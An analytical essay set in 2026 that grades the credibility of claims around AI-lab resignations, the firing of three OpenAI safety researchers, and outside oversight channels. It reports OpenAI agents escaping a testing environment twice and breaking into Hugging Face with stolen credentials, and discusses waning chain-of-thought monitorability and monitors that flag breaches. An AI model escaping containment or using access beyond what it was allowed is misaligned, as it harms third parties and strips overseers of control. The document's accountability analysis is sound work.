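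Benthall (2026) objected to the wording in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asking which outcomes Marks considered similarly bad. The objection is fair, because nobody can score a forecast of an undefined event. A permanent loss of human control and a pandemic that kills half of humanity might both qualify, but evidence about one would have little bearing on the other.

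Hubinger's most informative statement got less attention than his percentage. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks supported this, writing that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men were describing the current state of their own field, with direct access and at some risk of annoying an employer that was preparing to sell shares to the public. B2 is a fair grade for their statements. A reader deciding whether to worry learns more from them than from Coxon's thread.

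An open letter from July 2026 is a better measure of staff opinion than a handful of replies. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter shows that concern extended well beyond safety teams, but it does not show how many signatories shared Hubinger's estimate, since someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could also sensibly want the option of slowing down.

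### Money, publicity and earlier beliefs

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Anthropic was about to go public and he only had to wait, so giving up the equity is good evidence of his sincerity. Kokotajlo made a larger sacrifice, because he risked shares he had already earned. Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI. He stood to gain a little if alarming talk raises the value of AI companies, as some critics believe, and to lose if it leads governments to restrict them, so money doesn't explain his thread well.

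A future career is a more plausible influence. Coxon told *TIME* that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, explaining to people what the world will look like. Such a career would give him a stake in his later warnings, as Ken Alibek's biodefence business did for Alibek. When Coxon gave his first warning, he had no such stake, or only the prospect of one.

The publicity was well organised. paddo reported that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. One of its anonymous sources said that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner, for interviews timed to coincide with the resignation. Pirate Wires acknowledged that Coxon had insisted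 he was not working with any third party, according to its summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

The report and the denial both deserve C3. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, and its term for the firm's clients, "safetyists", suggests it was not neutral. Coxon had an obvious reason to want to appear independent. Both accounts could be true if he did not count using a booking service as working with an organisation. The firm's dated emails and invoices would settle the question.

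If Pirate Wires is right, readers should trust Coxon less about his own campaign, but his other claims are almost as credible as before. People want journalists to hear their warnings whether those warnings are true or false, so using a publicist is almost no evidence about whether a warning is true. Hubinger's confirmation doesn't depend on who arranged the interviews.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, raised Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The implication is that Coxon's fear came from before his job. This is a reasonable point about his forecast, because someone who expected disaster before joining OpenAI would probably still expect it on leaving, whatever he saw in between. His job therefore adds little weight to the prediction.

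It does not show that his reports are false. In the example of the skipped safety test, a good witness raised a 20% suspicion to 67%. If earlier beliefs doubled that witness's chance of making a false allegation, the suspicion would still rise, but only to 50%. It would fall only if the witness were more likely to make the accusation when it was false than when it was true, which is very rare.

Coxon's earlier beliefs could easily have affected how he judged a company's responsibility, but they are unlikely to have made him invent conversations with colleagues who could have contradicted him the same evening.

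Coxon made the same mistake as his critics when he spoke at Stanford in November. He dismissed the views of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, by saying that they only say things that help their stock price. Their interests are a reason to check their claims about AI regulation, but don't make those claims wrong.

### The missing receipts

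The most common complaint about the thread was that it offered no evidence. A *Fortune* reporter called for "receipts", meaning screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

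Krietzberg's description is accurate, and it's a good reason not to call Coxon a whistleblower, though Axios did. Whether the lack of documents weakens his testimony depends on the claim. His claim about colleagues doesn't need documents from him because Hubinger's post already supports it, but his charge of irresponsibility does need evidence. If OpenAI's managers had overruled a warning, Coxon could have said which warning and roughly when, even if his contract prevented him from publishing the email.

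Coxon told Lorenz that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. Those statements support the fear but not the charge, since a chief executive can say that AI is dangerous and still run a careful company. A better defence is that Coxon was mostly objecting to both companies' attempts to build AI that improves itself. They were doing this openly, so no leaked memo is needed to establish it.

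Forlini went too far in saying that Coxon offered no remedy. According to paddo, Coxon wrote in the sixth post that a solution might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Forlini also saw some value in his vagueness, since colleagues without documents may find it easier to speak after someone else has done so. But it would also become easier for people with nothing to report to speak.

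Two resignations in February 2026 show the difference a specific objection makes. Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not describe an occasion when Anthropic had failed to do so, which left outsiders with no event to investigate.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same month because the company had begun to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that people had confided their medical fears and private troubles to the chatbot, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. Outsiders didn't have to rely on her word about the decision, since OpenAI had announced it. Her prediction was uncertain, but they could check it by watching how the advertisements changed. Coxon's thread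 falls between the two, because he named a policy, the race to self-improving AI, but no decision.

### How the story changed in the press

Journalists had access to the thread, and Coxon gave interviews within a day, but their accounts still diverged, mostly on the points a reader would use to judge him. Two typical accounts are the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and the Indian article by Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

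| Subject | Version closest to the source | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Time at Anthropic | About four months, by Coxon's own account to Axios | Three years "at both Anthropic and OpenAI" (Huamani); since July, citing the Daily Caller (paddo) |
| Equity | Left two months before any Anthropic equity vested; kept OpenAI equity | "Gave up his shares" (Forlini); "stock options" (Kanchwala) |
| Who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 | "The people building AI" | Coxon himself (Forlini's headline); "some" developers (Huamani) |
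| Who called his account "broadly accurate" | Benton (Lichtenberg) | Marks and Benton (paddo) |
| Hubinger's job | Alignment science lead | Head of alignment (Forlini); head of alignment stress testing (The Bhutanese); "a serving executive" (The Next Web) |
| Day of the resignation | Tuesday | Monday (Nolan) |

Getting the day wrong does no harm, but the mistakes about equity matter because someone who gives up shares sacrifices more than someone who leaves before earning them. Those mistakes began with the headline of Axios' own article, which said he "gave up his equity", although the text explained that it had not vested.

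If Anthropic equity vests after six months and Coxon left two months before his vested, he had worked there for four months and joined around May. If he had joined in July, he would have had about four months left before vesting. The May and July dates can't both be right, and Coxon's own account is the more consistent one, though only an employment record would prove it.

Changing who holds the belief is the most serious error. Coxon reported what his colleagues thought, and several of them confirmed it. A headline that presents their view as his own prediction turns a B1 observation into a C6 forecast, and a reader who finds the forecast absurd may then reject the observation too. Attributing Benton's words to Marks is a smaller, common mistake that can lead readers to count one witness as two.

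### How many warnings to expect

AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few of them will probably resign with a public warning whatever the companies do. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year when nothing is wrong. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. If something is badly wrong and each person's chance doubles to 0.2%, the figure is 99.8%. That is only 1.05 times as likely, so the bare fact that somebody resigned with a public warning gives an outsider almost no evidence that something is badly wrong.

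The number of people who give warnings is more informative. On the same assumptions, a reader should expect about three warnings a year from a sound company and about six from a troubled one.

| Public warnings in a year | Likelihood ratio in favour of "something is wrong" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 51 |

One or two warnings would be reassuring, since a troubled company should produce more. Sharma and Coxon both left Anthropic in 2026, and on these figures their departures would count slightly in its favour. But the figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the normal rate were 0.01%, a normal company of the same size would produce a warning only about once every three years, and two in one year would be three times as likely at a troubled company as at a normal one. Nobody seems to have counted how many people leave each AI company in a year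 and how many of them issue a warning. A journalist could start by using LinkedIn to count departures.

The table also assumes that people decide independently. Coxon's success could easily prompt others to resign in public, and if it did, ten warnings in the month after his would be much weaker evidence than the table implies.

Selection matters far less when a witness reports something specific. If an engineer leaves with a genuine email cancelling a safety test, it doesn't matter whether she was one of three thousand people who might have spoken or one of ten. This is another reason for outsiders to want documentary evidence.

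### The Stanford conversation

On 9 November Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in a conversation with the political scientist Rob Reich. Grayson (2026) covered it for the student newspaper in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. Coxon was more specific about policy than he had been in September. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of AI computing power and an international agency to monitor chips and enforce the limit.

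He also said that AI companies want to go as fast as possible and give "lip service" to slowing down only so that worried employees don't leave en masse. He had been gone for two months, so he could not have seen how the companies reached their recent decisions. His theory is plausible, since leaders knew from the July letter how many of their staff were uneasy. But Nolan had reported in September that both companies had paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, which is more than talk. She also reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model. A company could have done both whether it sincerely wanted to slow down but was under pressure or only wanted to placate its staff.

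Coxon's strangest claim was that people at the Constellation Institute, an AI safety research centre, and members of the *AI 2027* team had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world. He admires the *AI 2027* team, so malice is an unlikely explanation. But Grayson paraphrased this remark, though he quoted others, and his article doesn't make clear whether Coxon heard the discussion himself. People who write scenarios professionally might well discuss a coup in order to prevent one. The claim is easy to investigate, because the *AI 2027* team is small, publicly named and answers journalists' questions. Until one of its members answers questions about the claim, it rates a 6.

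### The grades

| Claim | Coxon's access | Grade when made | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff seriously believe AI could kill everyone | Four months of conversations | B2 | B1 |
| Leaders at both companies are more frightened in private than in public | Some at Anthropic; he found OpenAI's leaders hard to read | C3 | C3 |
| Neither company acts responsibly | Three years in pretraining, outside the safety teams | C3 | C3 |
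| Anthropic had not cut corners on safety by September | Four months in one part of the company | C3 | C3 |
| AI will escape human control within a couple of years unless people act | Public evidence | C6 | C6 |
| Companies talk of slowing down only to placate staff | Had left two months earlier | C3 | C3 |
| AI safety figures discussed an Anthropic-led coup | Unclear | C6 | C6 |

For comparison, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence gets B2, and his 10% estimate gets B6. He is well qualified to make an estimate, but no one has a record of forecasting extinction accurately.

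### What senators and chief executives did

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Cruz, John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which paddo says he was already drafting. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty.

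OpenAI also responded, urging congressional offices on 9 September to pass safety legislation. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed, according to paddo. In an essay on pacing AI development published a day earlier, Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He accepted Coxon's account of the danger but rejected the temporary ban. His agreement is further evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. It is hard to say whether agreeing went against his interests, because a frightening product might put off some investors and impress others.

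The strength of the evidence does not explain the response to Coxon's resignation, because earlier, better-supported warnings did not produce a similar one. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power in May 2024 was specific, and half a dozen anonymous sources supported it within days. His post had 6.1 million views, and Congress did not rush to legislate. Coxon was more junior, had spent his career outside safety research and made no specific allegation, but his post had about 28 times as many views.

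Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the difference. One is that public opinion had turned against the industry, with 64% of respondents in one poll opposed to building data centres rapidly. The other is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible each time somebody repeats it. As Lichtenberg noted, a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

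Some of the reaction did follow evidence. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, an actual event that investigators could reconstruct. The attack also gave senators a reason for concern in 2026 that they had not had in 2024. But it happened in July, and the negotiations over the bill became news two days after Coxon's thread. Between those dates the public learned very little about the danger, apart from Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan. So although the evidence did a good deal to shape the subject of the legislation, the timing owed more to the reach of Coxon's post.

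Congress could learn much more from the same witnesses. House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, in case they won back the chamber. The committee could ask Hubinger which test results his estimate is based on, and Coxon which executives expressed fear to him and what they said. In the Musk trial, lawyers found out how much of Ilya Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati just by asking questions like these.

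## The 2026 OpenAI dismissals and the ways to check a disputed account

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without publishing any internal documents. Three weeks later, on 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* described emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the company and the researchers still disagree about the reason. Outsiders can check disputed accounts through independent inspectors, whistleblower laws and subpoenas, but each works for only some kinds of claims.

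### The Hugging Face hack and the emails before it

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and get information they needed for a task. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing. Staff shut them down only after the attack on Hugging Face.

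Other incidents came to light over the following weeks. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) lists ones involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. The three writers also point out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. They all help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check which company announced the attack first.

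The emails were sent months before the attack. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* report, the two employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

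The *Times* had seen the messages, so a document supports the warning, although readers had to trust the paper to describe it fairly. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from employees who were not authorised to speak and may not have known about every step a security team took. The broader charge, that OpenAI habitually neglected security, is an interpretation with some independent support. Security researchers outside the company said they had found bugs that let them read staff messages, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

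Hindsight makes such emails look more damning than they may be. Executives receive many warnings, so after almost any accident a reporter could find one that seems to predict it. These emails are more informative than most because the employees complained about monitoring during tests, which is when the agents escaped. A reader would still want to know how many other warnings the executives received in the same months and what they did about them.

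OpenAI later reported some evidence that better monitoring would have helped, which supports the two employees. On 29 October it said that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. But the engineers who built the monitors already knew what the agents had done, and a monitor that raises alarms all day would also have flagged the breach, so the result means little without the number of false alarms. An alarm also helps only if people respond well to it, and staff had noticed the earlier escape without preventing the next one.

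### What each side says about the dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, that they had violated its protocols. A week later the researchers published a letter they had sent to the groups that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they answered the accusations they knew of. Each of them also posted an account on X, and these accounts described three different reasons for the dismissals.

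| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason, by the researcher's account | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for the outside inquiry into the hack | The way he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator running the inquiry | METR's staff; his messages to them |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; negotiated with other companies on keeping reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The board members and executives who knew of the negotiations |
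| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | Her requests to the IT department; the executive |

OpenAI gave one explanation for all three dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three had broken policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not publicly identify the information or the people who received it.

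*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times reprinted on 23 October, gave more detail. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised it. A September article had said that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Other outlets that repeated this story seem to have got it from the *Wall Street Journal*, so readers should treat all these reports as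 one source.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he did share materials. OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of its case, as Korbak said. The two sides disagree about whether the information was sensitive and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was developing the rules for the Hugging Face inquiry as it went along. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute.

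Much depends on what the messages were about. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood to examine records of the hack, but its leak inquiry began with an article about Astra's design. OpenAI's case looks weak if the researchers discussed only the hack with Greenblatt, but much stronger if they discussed the design, even for safety reasons. Korbak had worked on both subjects, because he had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models was harder to monitor.

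The disappearing messages may make this impossible to settle, but they are weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 90% of people who leaked a design would have used disappearing messages, and so would 60% of safety researchers who had leaked nothing, since many of them worry about hackers. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 20% probability of guilt only to 27%.

### Who could confirm the accounts

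Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, without details, and put nothing in writing. His account of the call is first-hand, but only OpenAI could confirm it. Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident because the executive's inbox and her own appeared as one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access. If this is true, there should be two dated IT requests and a message to the executive, all held by OpenAI.

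METR declined to comment, and none of the three researchers answered NPR's interview requests. METR's silence is very weak evidence of who is right, because it would want to protect its access to OpenAI either way. Ryan Greenblatt could describe the chats, but he took part in them and has his own reputation to protect.

OpenAI's vagueness is also weak evidence. A company that had dismissed people for good reasons might still avoid publishing details that could expose its secrets or lead to a defamation suit. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the researchers about any specific concerns and predicted it would not. A private letter would not make any secrets public, so a refusal would count slightly against the company, though its lawyers might well advise silence if a lawsuit seemed possible.

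The letter also mentions a rumour that the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. The researchers say OpenAI never raised it with them. The rumour deserves a 6, because nobody has publicly described the memo or put their name to the accusation.

### Whether safety work was the real reason

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". It looks suspicious that all three worked on safety. If safety staff were 3% of the company, the chance that three people dismissed at random would all work on safety would be 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000.

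But a leak inquiry starts with people who knew about the design and talked to outside researchers, rather than a random sample of staff. Many of them will work on safety. If 60% do, the chance of picking three safety staff is 0.6³, or 22%. Retaliation against safety staff would produce the same pattern nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.6, which raises a 20% probability of retaliation to 54%. If 90% of the people the inquiry starts with work on safety, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability rises to 26%. OpenAI could narrow this range by saying how many people it investigated and which teams they came from.

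Both explanations could be partly true. Managers who are tired of an employee's campaigning may look harder for a breach of the rules, and they may find a real one. The most useful comparison would be with employees outside the safety teams who sent similar messages to outsiders. If OpenAI warned those employees but did not dismiss them, the researchers' explanation becomes much more likely, even if the researchers did break a rule.

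Koch and his co-authors emphasized the timing. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They wrote that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. But a company can promise to share information through channels it approves and still forbid employees to use others. The security team had also begun questioning the researchers in September, before Brockman signed.

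### The claims about safety practice

The researchers' main technical claim hardly depends on why they lost their jobs. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought", or have another program read it, to catch a model planning something harmful. The letter warns that this is becoming harder with the newest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called the ability to monitor reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and Koch reports that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-6 Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. These admissions may draw partly on Korbak's research, so they may not be fully independent of him, but they are still strong evidence because OpenAI had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

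The letter also contains a forecast that outsiders could test. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit auditors' access. In mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company, so it has not ended that work, although the researchers' public warning may be one reason. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much access the assessors get.

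| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *About the dismissals* | | |
| Korbak: OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR | B2 | First-hand, and OpenAI's remark to NPR fits |
| Wang: she opened the email by accident and reported it at once | B3 | First-hand, but nobody has published the records |
| The three: they were not the source of the article on Astra | C3 | Each can speak with certainty only for themselves |
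| The three: safety advocacy was the real reason | C3 | An inference about other people's motives |
| OpenAI: they broke clear policies more than once | C3 | Good access, but no details |
| OpenAI: safety concerns played no part | C3 | Only internal messages could show this |
| *About safety practice* | | |
| Two employees warned executives about monitoring | B2 | The *Times* read the emails |
| OpenAI added no security measures afterwards | C3 | Only the employees' word |
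| The three: newer models are harder to monitor | B1 | OpenAI has acknowledged it |
| The three: the dismissals have frightened the remaining staff | C3 | Plausible, but they had already left |

The claims about safety practice are better supported because more of them concern things somebody recorded or measured. A reader who can't decide whom to believe about the dismissals can still accept that OpenAI had early warnings and that its newest models are harder to monitor.

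### The letter from House Democrats

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. According to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies replied, but neither met the standard the members had set.

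On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman again, with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right questions, but the members could not compel OpenAI to answer them, and it does not seem to have published a reply.

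The letter's account of the two employees' emails cites the *Times*, so it does not corroborate the newspaper's report. The letter adds only one new fact, that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. Whether the omission was misleading depends on whether the members had asked about earlier warnings.

Sympathetic letters can also get things wrong. The members wrote that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. They assumed that the three had shared information, but the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The members also asked OpenAI to continue its pause on its most capable models, but according to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the pause on training and evaluating them had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the letter.

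### What outside inspectors can check

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. According to NPR, the report shed light on the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, though METR called its investigation brief. Such an inquiry can settle what AI agents did, because computers log their actions. It is much less likely to find out what managers knew, because inspectors who study server logs won't find a warning in an executive's inbox unless someone tells them to look there. The *Times* said a month after METR's report that nobody had previously reported the exchanges between employees and executives, so the inquiry evidently had not made them public.

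An embedded assessor, an outsider with access like an employee's, stays longer and can follow up such a tip. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

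METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" contained the estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be sincere, but readers saw METR's conclusion with little of the support for it, so they had to judge METR as they would any other witness, by its access, competence and record.

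METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The employees who wrote the report had better access than any former insider, so it would have rated well if judged on access alone. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones, so it did not fully concede METR's finding.

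Assessors depend on the company for access, which makes their criticism more credible than their praise. Suppose an assessor publicly criticises 40% of inaccurate company reports and approves 30% of them, but criticises 2% of accurate reports and approves 80% of them. A reader who starts out 50% sure that a report is accurate should be 95% sure that it is inaccurate after criticism, but only 73% sure that it is accurate after approval. METR's finding about Anthropic's report therefore deserves more weight than a favourable review would have.

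Assessors can also be too close to the people they might have to judge. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, so Apollo would be a poor choice to investigate his dismissal. This connection isn't a reason to distrust Apollo's tests of OpenAI's models.

Dismissals like these may make assessors less useful, because assessors depend on staff being willing to talk to them. If two employees know about a problem and each has a 60% chance of telling an assessor, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. If fear halves each person's chance to 30%, that figure falls to 51%. With five employees, it falls only from 99% to 83%, so fear does the most damage when few people know. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and a written rule would help protect both staff and secrets.

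### Legal channels

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at leading AI developers, so all three researchers would probably have qualified. Covered employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

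Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about much the same question. But SB 53 protects only reports to the people it lists, so it could cover a warning to a manager but not a Signal message to Greenblatt or a conversation with METR. A court could therefore rule against the researchers without deciding whether they were right about safety.

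The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would have similar limits. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would protect reports to government officials or inside the company about substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model, such as the ones William Saunders described to senators. No contract, including an exit agreement, could waive these rights. But the bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative future harms. It would not have protected Coxon's thread on X, which was public and described harms of that kind.

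In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. It suits people who learned about a breach through their work, and the office can ask the company for documents after receiving a report. This could help establish whether a developer had failed to assess a serious risk or report a serious incident, but it could not settle an employment dispute in San Francisco. EU protection against retaliation may also be of little use to someone who works there.

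Securities complaints concern what companies tell investors, and anyone can submit one to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bullock and Arnold report that the Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. A complaint could lead the Commission to compare a company's statements about security with its internal emails, although most complaints produce no public finding. These complaints became more important in 2026 because Anthropic sold shares to the public and OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

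Subpoenas can compel a company to produce documents or a witness to testify, but former employees can't issue them by themselves. Forty-two state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and have served a subpoena covering advertising, user data and internal policies, according to The Next Web. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's records, as happened in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

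| Channel | Who can start it | Claims it can help settle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's inquiry | The company, by invitation | What AI agents did in a particular incident | Covers only the records the company opens |
| Embedded assessors | The company, by contract | Current safety practice and the accuracy of company reports | Redactions, delays and agreed scope |
| SB 53 | Safety staff at leading developers | Serious dangers, breaches of the Act and retaliation for reporting them | Does not protect talking to outside evaluators or the press |
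| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and former employees | Specific dangers, security weaknesses and retaliation | Would not protect talking to watchdog groups or the press |
| EU AI Office tool | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Weak protection for staff outside Europe |
| Securities complaint | Anyone with information | Misleading statements to investors | Complaints rarely become public |
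| Subpoena | Attorneys general, regulators, committees, parties to lawsuits | Anything in emails, logs or sworn testimony | Slow, and documents may stay sealed |

Wang's account would be the easiest to resolve by subpoena, because a court would need only two IT requests and one message to an executive. Korbak's would take longer, because lawyers would have to question whoever made the exit call and then compare Korbak's messages to METR with the rules in force when he sent them.
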